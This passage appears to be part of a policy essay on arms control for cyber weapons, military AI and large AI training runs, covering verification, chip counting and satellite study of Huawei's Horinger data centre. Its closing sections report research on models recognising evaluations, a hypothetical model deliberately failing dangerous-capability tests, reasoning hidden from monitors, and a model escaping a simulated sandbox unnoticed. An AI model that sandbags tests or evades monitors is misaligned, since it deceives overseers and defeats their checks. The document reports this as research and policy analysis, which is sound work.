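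Gartzke and Lindsay also overstate how open nuclear forces are, since missile submarines depend on hiding. This weakens their argument less, because the argument requires only that each side believes the other can retaliate. They describe the danger as a slight increase in a minuscule risk, because nuclear crises are rare.

### North Korea's failed missiles

The press reported in 2017 that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon in 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. Such efforts are called "left of launch", because they come before the launch on a timeline. Green and Long, who call these efforts "alleged", use them as an example of a clandestine capability.

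Several North Korean missiles failed in 2016, but no public evidence ties any particular failure to the United States, and new missiles often fail without sabotage. Suppose a missile fails in seven of its first eight tests. If the design would normally fail half the time, the chance of a result at least this bad is about 4 per cent, so it would be reasonable to suspect sabotage. If it would normally fail 70 per cent of the time, the chance is about 26 per cent, and the failures would give little reason to suspect sabotage. Outsiders do not know the normal failure rate of a missile that has never flown before.

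North Korean engineers had better information, but they may not have known either. Their doubts could have helped the United States by making them distrust good equipment. In a crisis, a leader who doubts that his missiles will fly might be more cautious, or he might disperse them and let junior officers fire them.

In 2017 North Korea successfully tested missiles with the range to reach the United States. This could mean that the sabotage had failed or stopped, that Washington was saving its best methods for a war, or that there had never been much sabotage.

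### Rules for behaviour instead of weapons

Helene Pleil and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed experts, and concluded that traditional arms control does not really fit cyber tools, according to Computer Weekly's *Is a cyber arms control treaty out of reach*. Pleil suggested restricting how states use them instead. Governments have tried this in several ways.

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms, including that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. That December, hackers cut off electricity to part of Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. The norms gave Ukraine's supporters a rule to cite but did not prevent the attack.

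In *Confidence Building Measures*, Borghard and Lonergan (2018) see the UN group and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe as places to develop more modest steps when arms control is not feasible. The United States and Russia had taken one such step in June 2013, when they agreed to set up a telephone link between senior security officials and to send messages about cyber incidents through the centres that already handled notices of missile tests. These channels let a government ask about a suspicious intrusion before responding to it. The AI incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 is based on the same idea.

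The Obama administration reportedly used the link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Investigators found no evidence that hackers had changed any votes, but Russia had already stolen and leaked Democratic Party emails, and outsiders cannot tell whether the warning had any effect. The link carried the message but could not make a denial believable, which was the difficulty Schelling saw in offering assurances during a false alarm.

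The best evidence that a promise can change behaviour comes from September 2015, when Obama and President Xi Jinping pledged that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. A year later China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, noted reports from security firms and officials that such theft had tapered off. It was not clear how much the pledge had contributed, because some of the decline may have come before it, the United States had also threatened sanctions, and China was reorganising its military. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the pledge.

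That argument was at least possible because the victims could examine their own networks. American companies could find intrusions and hire investigators without anyone having to enter Chinese government systems. The hard part was showing that the thieves meant to help Chinese companies and not the Chinese military. An intruder preparing for a war has more reason to avoid detection than a thief does, and may leave the victim with nothing to investigate until the attack begins.

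### The December 2026 test results

In 2016 Gartzke and Lindsay assumed that only a few states with mature intelligence agencies could carry out the most sophisticated cyber operations. AI is making that assumption less safe. On 1 December 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. As recently as April, it had reported the first success by any model against a small, weakly defended network.

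The new network, Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute built it with a security firm, SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The work took five months. The institute deliberately left a weak route into its earlier networks for models to find, but not into this one. The models had no internet access, and the institute tested them without the safeguards that limit what the public versions will do.

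| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that its true success rate on this network is at least 78 per cent. These results are much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run had the same target.

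Some of the conditions helped the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, roughly what an attacker with a foothold would have. The network had automated defences but no security team to watch and respond. It was smaller than most companies' networks and had no real users, so the models had less to search but fewer ways in. The institute plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

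The results still support OpenAI's decision to put both models in its "Critical" category for cyber risk. One of OpenAI's tests for that category is whether a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

In Gartzke and Lindsay's argument, staying hidden matters as much as getting in, but the evidence of progress in staying hidden is weaker. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gave that model 52 per cent for evasion, compared with 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Nuclear command systems are presumably among the best defended, so success against Zero Energy does not show that either model could enter one.

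### Hidden flaws that do not stay hidden

AI also helps defenders find vulnerabilities. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes the head of the National Cyber Security Centre as saying that big technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

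AI shortens the life of a cyber weapon if it helps defenders find and fix flaws faster. Suppose an attack depends on three separate flaws. If defenders have a 2 per cent chance of finding and fixing each flaw in any month, the attack has a 48 per cent chance of still working after a year. If AI raises the monthly chance to 10 per cent, the attack's chance of still working after a year falls to about 2 per cent.

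A government in this position might use its access early in a crisis, before the access disappears, or hold back because it no longer trusts the access to work. If AI can also find replacement flaws cheaply, a state loses less by revealing one and, by Green and Long's reasoning, should be more willing to do so. But the faster repairs are mostly in commercial software, and military systems that run on old, isolated equipment may keep their flaws much longer.

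AI may benefit cyber attackers more than defenders for now. Dave Chismon, a senior official at the National Cyber Security Centre, says defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

### What rivals can learn from published tests

A simulated company network partly solves the problem of demonstrating a cyber weapon, because Britain could publish what the models achieved without giving up access to any real target. China and Russia can now read how quickly and cheaply an American model breaks into a certain kind of network, in results from an institute that did not build the model. Chinese leaders were already paying attention. Martin notes that China's top intelligence official had expressed concerns similar to those of Western agencies.

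Rivals cannot learn from the institute's results whether American or British agencies are using such models against them, which of their networks the agencies have entered, or what stronger unreleased models can do. They also cannot easily check the results with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI restricts it. The institute calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", so rivals have a minimum estimate of the models' ability but no maximum, and a cautious military planner may assume the worst.

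A government worried about cyber attacks can run AI models against copies of its own systems and repair the flaws they find, without needing anyone's agreement. Finding no flaws would not prove that nobody had already got in. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore also recommend backup communications and varied equipment, so that no single flaw can disable a state's nuclear forces. To deter an attack, the state would have to let its rivals know that the backups exist, but Gartzke and Lindsay do not explain how it could do this without helping those rivals work out what to attack.

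## AI in weapons and military command: checking what software will do

The AI models that broke into Britain's simulated network have no outward form that a rival could photograph. A rival could photograph an armed drone, but the picture would not show whether a person or a computer decides when it fires. For more than ten years, governments at UN talks in Geneva have discussed whether to regulate that decision. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), UN guidance defines autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

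A "smart" missile or vehicle may look the same as a "dumb" one, as Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group. An observer may see the sensors but not the algorithm that uses them.

### What observers could learn about one drone

Suppose a treaty allows a small armed drone only if a person approves every attack. The drone has a camera, a radio link and an onboard computer. A remotely piloted drone also needs the camera and link, and may well carry a computer to keep it level and bring it home if the link fails.

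| Observer | Could establish | Could not establish |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst with satellite photographs | The drone's approximate size, and how many stand in the open at a base | Whether a person approves each attack |
| Inspector on site | Weight, payload, sensors and computer, and the software installed that day if the owner allows it | What software the drone will have next week |
| Reviewer of test records | How one version of the software behaved in the recorded tests | Whether the owner handed over every record, or uses that version in the field |

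Inspectors get the best view of the software, but what they learn may soon be out of date. CNAS notes that a state could update its software after the inspectors leave, far more easily than it could build more missiles. Devices that monitor the software continuously might solve this. But if a state made an ordinary improvement on the eve of a conflict, the device would send an alert, and rivals might assume the state was breaking the agreement.

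Access to the software would also bring back the transparency–security trade-off. An inspector who learned how the drone recognises a tank could help his own army disguise its tanks. Scharre and Lamberth hope for methods that confirm how software behaves without revealing its contents. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain why this is harder than checking missiles. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could tell a banned missile from a permitted one by measuring the neutrons it gave off. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models have no comparable measurement that experts would all accept.

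Even a drone's owner may not know what its software will do. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, a paper available from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, notes that many AI models are opaque to the people who build and use them. If the drone makes no mistakes in 300 test attacks, its owner can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent, which could still mean 100 mistakes in 10,000 attacks. The calculation also assumes that conditions in war match those in the tests, and an enemy has a strong incentive to change them.

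### Rules about visible features and behaviour

States can avoid having to check software by regulating hardware instead. CNAS suggests that states worried about swarms of small autonomous drones could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how autonomous they are. Limits on range, payload or numbers would also apply whatever the software. Several Cold War treaties similarly restricted whole classes of missile, whether or not the missiles carried nuclear warheads.

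Such limits would reveal little beyond a force's size and location. But states would also have to give up remotely piloted weapons, and Scharre and Lamberth themselves consider military value the biggest obstacle to arms control. Small drones are also easy to store indoors, and a soldier can fit a civilian one with explosives. Limits on visible features would therefore be easier to check for large aircraft and ships than for the small drones that prompted the idea.

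States could instead agree on how autonomous systems should behave where others can see them, such as how an uncrewed warship should act near other ships. Each state could write its own software and keep it secret. A later update could still change the ship's behaviour, but other navies might notice.

Marking autonomous systems, perhaps with lights or a radio signal, would support such rules. If an approaching vessel with such a mark did not answer, a captain would know that nobody was aboard and might be slower to treat the silence as hostile. But the mark could also tell an enemy which drones would keep working if it jammed their radio links. A state could easily use a false mark or switch off a real one, so marking is a confidence-building measure for peacetime and would not verify anything about the drone in the example.

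### Records, testing standards and declarations

Irma Argüello, who heads an Argentine foundation, proposes in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI* (2026) that states keep records of decisions, software changes and tests, mainly so that they can reconstruct their own accidents and hold somebody responsible. Reviewers under a treaty could also use these records. If the records showed that one operator had approved 60 attacks in ten minutes, an average of ten seconds each, that would be good evidence that human approval had become a formality.

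These records would expose targets, tactics and what the sensors could detect, so a state at war would be very unlikely to share them with its enemy. It might let a neutral body examine them years later. To discourage tampering, it could give that body a digital fingerprint of each day's records. The body could then detect any later change, but it could not use the fingerprint to check whether the original entries were true.

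Shared testing standards would be less intrusive. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas lists measures that states could consider, such as publishing their best practices for testing AI, explaining in general terms how they review the legality of new weapons, and agreeing on a code of conduct for autonomous weapons. Describing test methods would give away little, whereas releasing test results could show an enemy where a weapon fails. Better methods should reduce accidents, but a rival would learn almost nothing about a particular weapon from a description of them. Self-reporting can also be inaccurate without any intent to deceive. Puscas gives the example of declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, where a state may submit wrong information simply because it was short of time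 or its agencies failed to coordinate.

The most detailed proposal comes from Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. The Vienna Document is an agreement among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe to exchange information about their armed forces. Miotto, who works for the organisation, would extend three of its practices to military AI:

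- States would declare their spending, research and doctrine for AI-equipped weapons.
- They would use existing contact points to explain accidents.
- They would demonstrate new types of weapon to foreign officers.

Miotto reasons that a neighbour who sees a new drone patrolling the border may care more about why it is there than about how well its software works. A state could show how an armoured vehicle finds its way around obstacles without sharing the algorithm or training data. This would protect its secrets, but it would not tell the neighbour why the drone is there. If a state demonstrates a drone with an operator approving every shot, observers still do not know whether the drone could have fired without approval.

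Miotto recommends voluntary measures because he thinks Russia's war against Ukraine makes states unlikely to amend the Vienna Document soon. The document also leaves out warships and nuclear command systems.

Romansky distinguishes measures that deal with capabilities, such as verification agreements, from those that deal with behaviour, such as hotlines and regular talks. For military AI, the behavioural measures look more achievable. They may prevent a misunderstanding about a stray drone, but they will do little to reassure a government that fears its rival is secretly building better drones.

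### AI in warning and targeting

Armed forces already use AI to interpret intelligence and plan attacks. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the commander of U.S. nuclear forces, who told Congress in March that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission and helped it analyse large amounts of data. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* (Hiebert) cites press reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude model in their operations in Iran, including to plan strikes. Outsiders know much less about how any government uses AI in nuclear command.

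In national reports for this year's review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and Russia both said that people would keep control of nuclear decisions. The United States and China affirmed the same principle in 2024. CNAS notes that restrictions on AI in nuclear command are probably not observable from outside, which would leave rivals unable to check these promises.

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, thinks AI will make nuclear war more likely, partly because leaders may feel they have to decide faster if machines find targets and propose responses faster. But AI could also give leaders more time. If missiles take 30 minutes to arrive and AI cuts the time needed to analyse the warning from ten minutes to two, leaders gain eight minutes. They could use those minutes to think or to strike back earlier, depending on their plans, which rivals cannot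 see.

Another danger is false confidence. Kimball warns of automation bias, the tendency of people under stress to trust a computer over their own judgement. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack is under way. An AI warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm 1 per cent of the time when there is no attack. If it raises the alarm, the chance of a real attack is still only about 9 per cent, so an operator who trusted the alarm would usually be wrong.

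Suppose an officer checks each alarm independently, confirming 90 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the false ones. A confirmed alarm would then mean a 64 per cent chance of attack. If the officer instead trusts the machine and confirms every alarm, the chance is still 9 per cent, but a leader who believes the check was independent will think it is 64. That is above the 60 per cent threshold for striking first in the earlier example based on Schelling's work.

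Kimball's third concern is that AI could help a state track its rival's nuclear forces and autonomous weapons could then wait near them. Fearing the loss of its second-strike force, the rival might strike first or build more weapons. This could happen even if the tracking did not work, since the rival cannot inspect the software and may assume the worst. The forecasts for submarines are fairly reassuring, but land-based mobile missiles are probably more exposed because they have less room to hide and satellites can photograph the roads they use.

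The evidence for these dangers is uneven:

- **Models playing leaders.** Fujimoto and Benz describe simulations in which Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models make decisions for imaginary countries. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. A 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results. These models are now old, and no government is known to let a language model make such decisions alone.
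- **Errors in targeting.** Wan and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, describe an American missile strike that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that found a likely cause in out-of-date data, processed by an AI-driven system, that still listed the school as a military site. The case suggests how a wrong entry can survive in a fast process, but the same entry could have misled human analysts.
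- **Nuclear crises.** In an editorial, Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that India used autonomous weapons against nuclear-related sites in its 2025 war with Pakistan. He gives no details of what AI contributed, and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons.

There is some evidence that AI can mislead the people who use it, but its effect on a nuclear crisis is still conjecture. The conjecture is plausible enough to justify modest precautions. Kimball recommends "firebreaks", such as keeping AI warning software physically disconnected from the systems that launch weapons, along with regular reports and independent audits. Rivals would struggle to verify a firebreak, but it would benefit the government that built it even if nobody else believed it existed.

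### The talks at the end of 2026

The main UN talks on AI weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. Before their review conference in November, seven countries called for a draft treaty in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador then suggested a slower schedule, with 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

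The conference, which ended on 21 November, assigned a group of government experts to draft an "international instrument" in 2027 and 2028, but members put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to one. The Swiss hosts called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

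The missing legal commitment may matter less than the campaigners think. After reviewing the history of arms control, CNAS found that an agreement's legal status had little or no bearing on its success. States held back mainly because they feared that rivals would respond in kind, and they needed some way to see what those rivals were doing. They also complied better with simple bans, such as the one on blinding lasers, than with rules that allowed a weapon in some circumstances. A requirement for human control is one of these conditional rules, and a binding treaty would not make compliance easier to check.

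Support has fallen for the declarations issued at a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the first declaration, in The Hague in 2023. The United States and more than 60 other countries signed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed. According to Hiebert, the United States, China, Russia and Israel refused.

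The UN General Assembly has taken a broader approach. Argüello explains that the Assembly's 2025 Resolution 80/58 reaffirms that international law applies to military AI throughout its life, from early design to retirement. Governments held informal exchanges under the resolution in Geneva in June 2026, but Kimball calls them inconclusive. Another resolution, 80/23, urges nuclear powers to publish policies that keep their command systems under human control. Other states could quote a published policy if a government later reversed it, but the policy would not show them how the system works.

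### Going ahead without the major powers

Wan and colleagues think willing states should stop waiting for consensus. Their model is the Oslo Process, which began in 2007 after talks on cluster munitions had stalled in the same UN convention. The participants agreed on their goal in advance, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups. The resulting treaty has 111 signatories. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since, but Wan and colleagues argue that using them now damages the user's reputation.

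They also studied 128 arms control agreements and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight at all, which they see as a warning. But some agreements without any formal means of checking compliance have worked. CNAS gives the 1899 ban on expanding bullets as a largely successful example.

A treaty among willing states could settle definitions, testing standards and what records to keep, and other countries might adopt these later. But it would do little to reassure a state that fears American, Chinese or Russian drones. The stigma would also be harder to enforce than the one against cluster munitions, because unexploded munitions lie on the ground for anyone to find, while wreckage from a drone may not show whether a person chose its target.

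Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. Writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research group sceptical of arms control, they argue that AI does not fit the "count-and-cap" logic of past treaties, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email and an inspector would find no difference in it. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument.) They expect China to cheat on any agreement while American law holds the United States to it. They want Washington to deny its rivals advanced chips, chip-making tools and expertise.

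Their objection is convincing against a treaty that tries to limit AI in general. It is weaker against limits on particular weapons, because inspectors can count large armed drones whatever software they run. It also does not apply to contact points or rules for ships, because neither requires counting anything. One-sided compliance is a real risk wherever cheating is hard to detect, but that is a reason to choose rules that states can check are being followed and to avoid relying on rules they can't.

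They say that inspections and ceilings cannot work for computing power. But their alternative, an export ban, also depends on monitoring, because it works only if the United States can find out where the chips go. They admit that enforcement has gaps. Singapore has charged three men over a scheme that allegedly concealed the destination of servers with restricted chips, and Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. Better enforcement could slow a rival's work on its most advanced models, but it would do much less about the drone in the example, because software that recognises a vehicle can run on cheap chips sold almost everywhere.

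## Large AI training runs: monitoring chips as a stand-in for capability

The most capable general-purpose AI models need far more computing power than the software in a small drone. Each is produced by a training run, a computation that uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The amount of computation, or the chips that supply it, is usually called compute. A large run needs a large building, as much electricity as a town, and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

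A finished model is much harder to track than the chips used to train it. It is a file of numbers, and a trillion two-byte numbers would fit on a two-terabyte drive. Its owner can copy the file, and nobody can tell from looking at the file what the model can do. The amount of compute used in training gives at least a rough idea. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite a correlation of more than 95 per cent between training compute and scores on standard tests. Daley adds that a large training run produces evidence before the model is finished, when other governments can still react.

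### Counting the chips

Daley imagines an agreement under which the United States and China each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other side monitor it. The agreement would give warning without limiting what either side could build. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examine how governments could check such a declaration.

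Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agreement covers training runs of more than 10 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). A company declares a run on 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. It says the other 5,000 chips in the same data centre will answer customers' questions. The monitor has to check that the declared run is what the company says it is, that the 5,000 chips are not doing a second run, and that the company has no chips elsewhere.

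Inspectors could begin by counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart say this could start immediately if governments allowed it. They would rather follow chips from the factory than search for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and several small data centres can share one run. Chips could also report their location by answering signals from known servers. A reply that arrives within a millisecond must come from less than 150 kilometres away, since no signal travels faster than light. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could have a different machine answer for it.

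An inventory has to be almost complete to be useful. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips by March 2026, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI given in Cottier and Bye (2026), *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. If an inventory missed 2 per cent of them, 30,000 chips would be unaccounted for, more than the declared run uses. Chips could go missing because somebody smuggled them, sold them before the agreement or falsely reported them broken.

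### What satellites show at Horinger

Cottier and Bye's study of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of what outsiders can learn without inspectors. The site has three groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One group has so few cooling towers that it probably does not hold powerful AI chips. In the other two groups, the analysts found four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment. They used the type, size and number of the cooling units to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated that the buildings could hold up to 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

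Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a dated record of the site, lowers that figure by about a quarter because only 76 per cent of the server racks in the area are reportedly in use. It lists three of the buildings as operating by August 2026. Signs that they were running included water vapour above a cooling tower, parked cars, and coloured smears that spinning fans leave in satellite images.

The photographs do not show which chips are inside, so the analysts inferred this from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after they are sold. They estimated about 113,000 Huawei chips, with as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit of comparison. Their 90 per cent range runs from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

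Epoch AI puts Horinger's peak speed at 1.6 × 10²⁰ operations a second. If its chips did useful work at 30 per cent of that speed, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 24 days. It would take 54 days at the low end of the range and 14 at the high end. So outsiders can be fairly confident that Horinger could finish such a run within two months, but they can't tell whether it has ever done one. Huawei's servers are for both training and running models, according to the company's documents.

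Huawei built the site openly. Construction began with an official ceremony, and Epoch AI used a local government announcement to date one of the buildings. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders can measure a data centre they know about, but weak evidence that they could find a hidden one. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, whereas Scher and Thiergart think this may be difficult. Evidence from Horinger gives some support to Scher and Thiergart, because cooling equipment was the main feature that distinguished the AI buildings from their neighbours, and a cheating government would try to hide it.

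### Checking what the chips are doing

In the example, the monitor now knows that the data centre has 25,000 chips but not how the company is using them. One approach is to make some of them unsuitable for large runs. Chips that train a model together have to exchange very large updates, while chips used to answer questions need to send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The monitor would not have to see any of the company's code. At one megabyte a second, a group could send out more than 100,000 words of text a second, but it would need 23 days to send a single full update for a model of a trillion numbers. That would fall to less than six hours if engineers found a way to compress the updates a hundredfold.

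Another approach is hardware attestation, in which a chip keeps a signed record of the programs it runs. Companies already use simple versions to protect their data. Baker and colleagues think attestation could eventually give the clearest view of what chips do, but each government would have to trust chips that its rival's companies might have designed with hidden flaws. Scher and Thiergart describe a separate secure processor that both sides could inspect and attach to existing chips. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

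A monitor could also rerun parts of the training. The company would save copies of its model at intervals during the run. The monitor would choose some intervals at random, redo the training from the copy at the start of each, and check whether the result matched the next copy. If 5 per cent of the recorded intervals were false, 60 such checks would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. If only 1 per cent were false, the chance would be 45 per cent. The company might also design its data or code to pass the checks. To keep the model secret, the monitor would have to work in a data centre that both governments trusted.

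Suppose these checks confirm the declared run. The other 5,000 chips could supply 10.8 million chip-hours over the same 90 days. If the company can account for 0.8 million of them, the remaining 10 million are too few for a second run above the limit. But a run of 20 million chip-hours could be hidden across ten data centres with 2 million unexplained chip-hours each.

None of these devices would reveal a chip missing from the inventory, because nobody would have attached a device to it, but somebody who works with the chip might report it. If 200 people know about a secret run and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87 per cent. With only 20 people, it is 18 per cent. A government would presumably choose loyal people and threaten them, so the real chances could be much lower. Baker and colleagues would also use staff interviews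 and ordinary espionage.

| Method | What it could prove | What it could leak | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | How many chips are at declared sites | The size of a country's AI industry and which sites do military work | Inspectors could start now |
| Satellite observation | That a large site exists, and roughly how much it can compute | Little that rivals cannot already see | In use |
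| Network limits | That a group of chips cannot efficiently join a large run | The layout of the data centre | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Hardware attestation | Which programs a chip ran | Code and models, if the security fails | Commercial versions exist but may not withstand a determined state |
| Repeating samples of the work | That the declared run happened as described | The model and its training data, if the trusted site leaks | Not ready |
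| Whistleblowers | That somebody knows of a violation | Anything else the person knows | Needs no new technology |

Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, and believe that a full version of each of their six "layers" of verification could work on its own. This is a judgement about designs, many of them unbuilt. They expect that states could evade the methods that rely on chips and attached devices until much more research has been done.

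### When chip counts mislead

Even a perfect count of chip-hours would not measure what a model can do. If better algorithms every year halve the compute needed for a given ability, an ability that takes 40 million chip-hours to train today will take 5 million in three years, well below the limit in the example. Governments could keep lowering the limit, but then it would cover more ordinary commercial work and require more intrusive monitoring.

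A country can also train models on chips outside its borders. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's remote use of foreign data centres in 2026 at the equivalent of a million H100 chips, about 12 times the estimate for Horinger. It forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Satellite monitoring of China would miss all of this. The foreign companies that own the chips could report who rents them, which is why Daley says a real agreement would need other countries' cooperation.

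Some abilities appear only after the main training run. A model may solve harder problems with more time to reason about each one, and this takes compute when people use the model, not when its developer trains it. Daley therefore defends compute as a near-term warning sign, not as a permanent measure of ability. Scher and Thiergart also expect that agreements may eventually have to cover what happens after the main run.

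### Models that suspect a test

Governments could avoid the problem by testing finished models directly, but they would have to confirm that the model they tested was the one its owner used. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of such tests is still at an early stage. Models may also behave differently when they appear to recognise a test.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute on 2 December 2026, reports that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that models sometimes change their behaviour depending on whether they are monitored. The 96 per cent figure makes good behaviour in such a test less reassuring,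 though it does not show that the model hid any ability.

The same problem could affect tests of ability. Suppose a model can complete 80 per cent of a set of dangerous tasks but, when it suspects it is being tested, deliberately fails half of those. The testers will record 40 per cent, and if the agreement requires precautions only above 50 per cent, the precautions will not apply. A government could also train its model to do badly on a rival's tests. A high score is therefore much better evidence of high ability than a low score is of low ability.

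Testers have tried to detect this kind of behaviour by reading the reasoning that models write down as they work, but this method is also becoming less reliable. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models could do this only with problems that would take the student six minutes or less. A model that can reason this much without writing might also recognise a test and decide how to respond without showing it in its written reasoning.

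Monitoring only a model's actions also has limits. In another experiment, the institute asked models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 was tested with its safeguards off. In the weakest environment, 45 per cent of its attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind the report, that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

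These results help the case for monitoring compute, despite its faults, because a chip count does not depend on how a model behaves.

### When better monitoring means better spying

Chip monitoring has a political problem that better sensors might make worse. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) extends the argument about transparency and security that she and Coe applied to Iraq. She asks whether a state can use a monitoring technology without its rival's consent, whether it can show the rival exactly what it has collected, and whether the technology also helps the rival hide things.

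Vaynman calls the second quality "demonstrable control" and explains it by comparing an inspector with a fixed camera. A host can decide where the inspector goes and confiscate his notes, but it can't control where he looks or what he remembers. With the camera, the host can check where it points and how sharp its pictures are.

AI does badly by this standard. A host can't easily tell what a rival's software will extract from the data, and the rival can't explain how the software works without revealing its own abilities. Hosts used to have a good idea of which details to hide, but they can be less sure when software can combine many harmless details into something useful. Vaynman expected AI to help states analyse satellite pictures but, on balance, to make agreements less likely. Some of her evidence concerns image-recognition software that a few stickers could fool, a weakness of the technology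 at the time. Her point about secrecy doesn't depend on that weakness and becomes stronger as the software improves.

Daley applies this argument to compute. Records of chip use could show how often a company runs experiments, how reliable a country's chips are, and how quickly it could assemble compute in an emergency. A rival could store the records and analyse them years later with better AI. The monitored state therefore restricts what it shares. This makes the rival less certain that the state is complying, so the rival asks for more access, which makes the monitored state more worried about spying. Politicians who oppose the agreement can use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, as opponents of the nuclear test ban did. Better monitoring technology could then make an agreement harder to reach.

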